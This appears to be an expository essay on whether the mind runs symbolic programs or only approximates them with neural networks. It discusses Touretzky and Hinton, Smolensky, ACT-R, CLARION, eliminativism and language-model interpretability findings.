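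They compare this program with a network that has four input units, two hidden layers of four units and one output unit. In the first hidden layer, two units stay off if the first two digits match, and the other two stay off if the last two match. Any activity in the output unit means no. For the digits 0, 1, 0, 0, the program answers no, because only the last two match. The network's first hidden layer has activations 0, 1, 0, 0, and its output is 0.01, which also means no. Resetting the first two hidden units to 0, as though the first two digits had matched, lowers the output to 0, which means yes. The program also answers yes if the result of its first check is changed to a match. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the program, but an implementation can contain machinery that the program leaves out.

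In *A Distributed Connectionist Production System*, Touretzky and Hinton (1988) built a network that follows if-then rules. Its working memory holds triples of letters, such as F A B. With 25 letters there are 15,625 possible triples, but the memory has only 2,000 units. Each unit responds to 216 triples, and the network stores a triple by turning on all of the units that respond to it, which number about 28.

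In a typical rule, if working memory contains the triples x A B and x C D, where x is the same letter in both, the network adds G x P and deletes x R x. Forty units stand for each rule, and another 333 units jointly stand for the possible values of x. Two more groups each select one triple from working memory. Like the Necker cube network, the system settles on the combination that fits best, here one rule, one letter and two triples. The rule's units then change working memory, and the cycle starts again. A loop of six rules ran overnight and fired more than 1,000 times without an error.

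Touretzky and Hinton's production system refutes the claim that a network with distributed representations cannot apply explicit rules with variables. They acknowledged that critics could say they had "merely implemented a very simple production system in peculiarly inefficient way". Their implementation is also exact only under favourable conditions. When they stored five triples that shared two letters, such as F A A and F A B, some triple they had not stored had on average 86% of its units on. With random triples, they had to store about 20 before an unstored triple reached 75%. Deleting triples gradually weakened others, and when several rules nearly fitted, the network could settle on a wrong match.

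The implementationist's main difficulty is explaining why a brain would run a program exactly. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, observed that programmers can ignore transistors because engineers design the circuits to carry out a fixed set of instructions. Learning, by contrast, only reduces a network's errors, and the result need not have an exact symbolic description. Touretzky nevertheless expected that any network that mastered tasks as rich as language and reasoning would have to develop a symbolic level. Networks trained on varied data do develop abstract codes, which gives this idea some support, although shortcuts often persist alongside those codes.

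### Symbols as an approximation

Smolensky thought that networks turning out merely to implement symbolic programs would be "a genuine defeat" for the research many connectionists were pursuing. He compared symbolic theories to Newtonian physics, which is accurate for planets and fails for electrons. Quantum physics explains why Newton's laws work where they do. In the same way, a theory of networks should explain when symbolic descriptions of thought work and when they break down.

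Smolensky illustrated the difference with coffee. Subtracting a network's pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee but includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting with a can of coffee would leave a different pattern. The patterns for coffee overlap enough to have similar effects in most situations, so it is useful to speak of a symbol COFFEE, although no single pattern occurs every time.

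Smolensky also distinguished two ways of thinking. The "conscious rule interpreter" follows instructions one at a time, as a beginner does when applying a formula in physics. The "intuitive processor" handles perception, fluent speech and expert judgement. Symbolic theories describe conscious rule-following closely and intuition only roughly, but in his account the same network does both. A person who has memorised a rule as a sentence recalls the whole sentence when a situation fits its "if" part, then acts on it by using their ability to understand language. With practice, the network's connections change until the person reaches the answer before recalling the rule.

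This explains why people can memorise a rule in a minute but need months to become fluent, and why experts often cannot say how they reach an answer. The theory also predicts that intuition will appear to follow rules on well-posed problems and will compromise on contradictory ones, as the electricity network did. In 1988 the theory was vague about how large the departures from the rules should be, and nobody could build a network that understood language well enough to follow memorised instructions.

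Smolensky's later work is more precise. In 1993 he and Prince proposed optimality theory, in which a grammar is a ranked list of constraints that words may violate. Speakers choose the pronunciation that best satisfies the constraints overall. Hawaiian ranks the constraint against ending a syllable with a consonant above the constraint against adding vowels, so "Christmas" became "Kalikimaka". English ranks them the other way round. A settling network also chooses the best compromise, but in optimality theory no number of violations of a lower constraint can outweigh one violation of a higher one. A network can follow this rule only if each weight is larger than the combined effect of all those below it, and it is unclear why brains would have such steeply graded weights.

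In 2014 Smolensky, Matthew Goldrick and Donald Mathis described "gradient symbols", which can be present to a degree. The first sound of a word being planned might be 70% K and 30% G. Processing pushes this blend towards a single symbol, but traces of the other can survive. Goldrick and Sheila Blumstein had found evidence of such blends in 2006, in recordings of people saying tongue-twisters made of syllables like "keff" and "geff". When a speaker said G by mistake for K, the G sounded slightly more like a K than an intended G did. If the mistake came from a program swapping one symbol for another, the G should sound ordinary. Implementationists can answer that the blend arises later, in the control of the muscles.

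### Hybrid minds

Rapaport (1996), in *Compromises between These Approaches*, noted that the tasks symbolic programs do well, such as reasoning and playing games, tend to be hard for people or to need teaching. Abilities that come naturally to people, such as parts of vision and learning, seem to suit networks better. This suggests that the mind contains both kinds of system, as in Pinker's words-and-rules theory.

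The best-developed hybrid is ACT-R, the current form of Anderson's production system. The graded activation that helps it choose among its symbolic facts has a base level, B, which depends on how often and how recently the system has used the fact:

B = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + … + tₙ^(−0.5))

Here t₁ is the number of seconds since the first use, t₂ the number since the second, and so on. Suppose someone used the fact 7 + 8 = 15 three times, 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago. The terms are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8, so B is −0.22. If the person doesn't use the fact for another hour, B falls to about −3.0. ACT-R adds a boost for facts related to the present context and some random noise, then retrieves the matching fact with the highest total if that total exceeds a threshold. Retrieval time is proportional to e^(−activation), so if nothing else changes, retrieving the fact after the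 hour takes about 16 times as long.

The formula also has a basis outside experiments on memory. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler found that a word's chance of appearing in a *New York Times* headline falls with the time since it last appeared and rises with how often it has appeared before, much as the formula describes. The formula therefore makes the facts a person is most likely to need the easiest to retrieve. The theory predicts smooth curves of practice and forgetting even though each fact is a discrete symbol structure.

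CLARION, which the cognitive scientist Ron Sun developed, combines rules and networks more directly. Its upper level contains rules that a person could state, and its lower level contains networks trained with methods such as backpropagation. Both levels influence which action the system takes. When an action that the lower level favours succeeds, the upper level may form a rule from it, and later successes and failures widen or narrow that rule. Skill can therefore come before the rule, whereas in Smolensky's account of instruction the rule comes first.

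People sometimes acquire skills they cannot explain. In 1984 Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent had people control the output of a simulated sugar factory by changing the number of workers. Practice improved their control but not their answers to questions about how the factory worked, while verbal instructions improved only their answers. A model with two levels easily explains these results.

Smolensky asked how the two halves of a hybrid would communicate, and how a skill would pass from one to the other. ACT-R and CLARION give detailed answers, but their designers chose those answers, along with many adjustable parameters, so a good fit to an experiment is weaker evidence than it would be for a simpler theory. The hybrid view is also compatible with implementation, since a mind could be a hybrid at one level of description and purely a network at the level below. Lebiere and Anderson (1993),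 in *A Connectionist Implementation of the ACT-R Production System*, built ACT-R's production system as a network that stores facts in associative memories.

### Symbols for the problem, networks for the procedure

Griffiths and colleagues assign the two theories to different levels of Marr's scheme rather than to different parts of the mind. They use Marr's comparison with birds, in which aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how a bird flies. In their view, logic and grammar correspond to aerodynamics, and networks correspond to the feathers, muscles and bones. Someone who reasons in accordance with logic therefore hasn't necessarily applied rules of logic.

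The proposal predicts that people will closely but imperfectly match the symbolic ideal, and that a good network model will match their errors as well as their correct answers. It also gives a reason to keep symbolic theories even if the brain contains no symbols, because explaining why a network answers 85 to 47 + 38 requires mentioning addition.

Classical theorists have little reason to accept this as a compromise. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about the mind's procedures, which Griffiths and colleagues assign to networks. The findings inside language models also suggest that these procedures may contain something like symbols. Griffiths and colleagues allow that networks might simply implement symbolic systems, or might differ from them so much that psychologists should drop symbols altogether, but they expect the truth to lie in between.

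When a language model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", some of its attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others suppress the repeated name, and the model continues with "Mary". Researchers can describe these steps as a short program, but the description fails when the sentence's grammar changes in small ways that people would hardly notice.

### Doing without symbols

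Eliminativists think that if networks explain the mind, psychologists should conclude that mental symbols do not exist. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a 1988 commentary on Smolensky, Stich compared symbols to caloric, the fluid that the chemist Antoine Lavoisier believed caused heat. The caloric theory's predictions grew more accurate for decades. Physicists then found that a theory of moving molecules did better, and concluded that caloric did not exist.

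A new theory can correct an old one without showing that the things the old one described don't exist. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but nobody concluded that there were no planets. Stich therefore had to argue that mental symbols are more like caloric, the heat fluid that physicists decided did not exist. In a symbolic model, a person who stops believing that the hippie touched the debutante adds a symbol for "not" to an existing structure. A network that learns to give the opposite answer changes weights throughout, and usually no identifiable part represents the proposition both before and after. Stich admitted that it is a judgement call whether this difference is deep enough to show that mental symbols don't exist.

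In 1990 Stich, William Ramsey and Joseph Garon extended the argument to everyday beliefs. Paul Churchland had already argued in 1981 that our ordinary talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and a poor one, because it had barely changed since the ancient Greeks and explained little about sleep, learning or mental illness. He and Patricia Churchland expected neuroscience to replace much of it with a theory of how patterns of brain activity turn into other patterns.

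If Stich is right, researchers who look inside a successful network should rarely find anything that works like a separate word or fact. This prediction has not held up well. Changing one part of a language model's internal state often changes its behaviour in the way that replacing a symbol would. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues altered the weights in a single layer of a GPT model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to differently worded questions. In 2023, however, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the best layer to edit was often not the one where tests had located the fact. So researchers can change a fact separately even if the network does not store it in one place. These results are about networks and do not bear directly on the Churchlands' doubts about belief and desire.

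In 1989 the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson proposed a milder view, "representations without rules". They accepted that thoughts have sentence-like structure but denied that any program governs how one thought leads to another. A basketball player deciding where to pass has to keep track of the other players, the score and the team's plan, and any of these can outweigh the rest. Horgan and Tienson therefore expected psychology to find only "soft laws", with exceptions that nobody could list in advance.

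Aizawa objected in 1994 that one can always write exact rules for a network, and Guarini replied that such rules would not help anyone model thinking. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to test, because if psychologists fail to find a program, there may be none, or it may be very complicated.

### Telling an exact program from an approximate one

Overall accuracy cannot distinguish implementation from approximation, because a program running on faulty hardware makes mistakes and a good approximation may make very few. The pattern of departures from the rules is more informative.

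| Evidence | If a network runs the program exactly | If the program is an approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | A step goes missing, or one whole item replaces another | Items blend, and untypical cases go wrong even when there is plenty of time |
| Timing | Time depends on the number of steps | Time also depends on how familiar or typical the content is |
| Changes to an internal state | The effect follows the program for every item | The effect follows the program for familiar items and less reliably for others |

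Response times are sometimes evidence for a step-by-step program. In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman found that the time first-grade children took to add two digits rose by about 400 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller number, as if they counted up from the larger one. For adults, the increase was only about 20 milliseconds, which is too fast for counting. The simplest explanation is that adults recall the answer, and recall the sums they have practised most slightly faster. But Groen and Parkman pointed out that adults might recall every answer equally fast and fall back on counting in about one problem in 20, which would produce the same average, so an effect that looks gradual can come from a mixture of two exact procedures.

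Typicality judgements are also ambiguous. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated 4 a better example of an even number than 106, although being even is not a matter of degree. People may just find some even numbers easier to bring to mind. Lupyan's 2013 finding is more informative. Some educated adults classified 798 as odd, even without time pressure, and such errors occurred even among people who could state the rule. A program that checks the last digit should classify 798 as reliably as 400. Unless these people looked at the wrong digit, the result counts against an exact program for such judgements. It does not favour Smolensky over ACT-R, which can also retrieve a similar fact by mistake.

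Interventions are a more direct test, but so far researchers can make them precisely only in artificial networks. The edits to GPT-OSS had the intended effect about 90% of the time. That result would support implementation if the failures were random, and approximation if they were concentrated on unusual items. Two other networks complicate this test. Touretzky and Hinton intended theirs to run a program, but its errors depend on how similar the stored items are. The electricity network that Smolensky offered as an example of approximation can follow the laws of physics exactly in ideal conditions.

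A better comparison would use self-contradictory problems, which require a classical theorist to add rules. The case for approximation would be much stronger if one network model predicted people's answers to every kind of contradiction while the classical account needed a new rule for each.

### Whether the choice of level is a matter of fact

The choice between symbolic and connectionist descriptions depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain. Chalmers notes that a computer can run a text editor and a clock at the same time, so there is no one program that it "really" runs. But it does not run every program, and whether it runs a particular one is a matter of fact. On this view, a psychologist who prefers symbolic descriptions and one who prefers networks could both be right about the same mind.

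The psychologist Gregory Stone, in a commentary printed beside Stich's, argued that levels of analysis are mainly practical tools. His example was an experiment in which people shifted their attention to a stream of digits and then misremembered the order of the first few. Scores for how early each digit seemed to come fitted the results closely but did not explain them. A model in which attention opens gradually, like a gate, explained the scores, and a network model linked the gate to other facts about short-term memory. Each description helped researchers find the next, and Stone doubted that they could have learned as much by going straight from the data to the network.

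Geiger and colleagues show that even facts about implementation depend on what counts as a part of the system. A device could check the same four digits as their network, but store whether the first two match and whether that result agrees with the result for the last two. It has no separate store for whether the last two match, but that result follows from the two it does store. A theorist who counts combinations of stores as parts can say that the device runs the original program, while one who counts only separate stores has to deny it.

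If theorists allow any combination, however complicated, implementation becomes trivial again. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that sufficiently flexible mappings could perfectly match a language model with random weights to a procedure it could not carry out. The mapping, rather than the network, was doing the computation. Mappings must therefore be limited in some way, and Geiger and colleagues suggest judging a description by how well it predicts what a system will do in new cases.

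Once theorists agree on a limit, it is a matter of fact whether a brain runs a given program exactly. Whether an approximate program is close enough to describe the mind also depends on how many failures one will tolerate. This makes it hard to say whether mental symbols are unreal, like caloric, or real, like the planets. A psychologist who requires laws without exceptions will side with Stich, while one who accepts that Newton's laws describe real planets has no reason to deny that approximate symbols are real.
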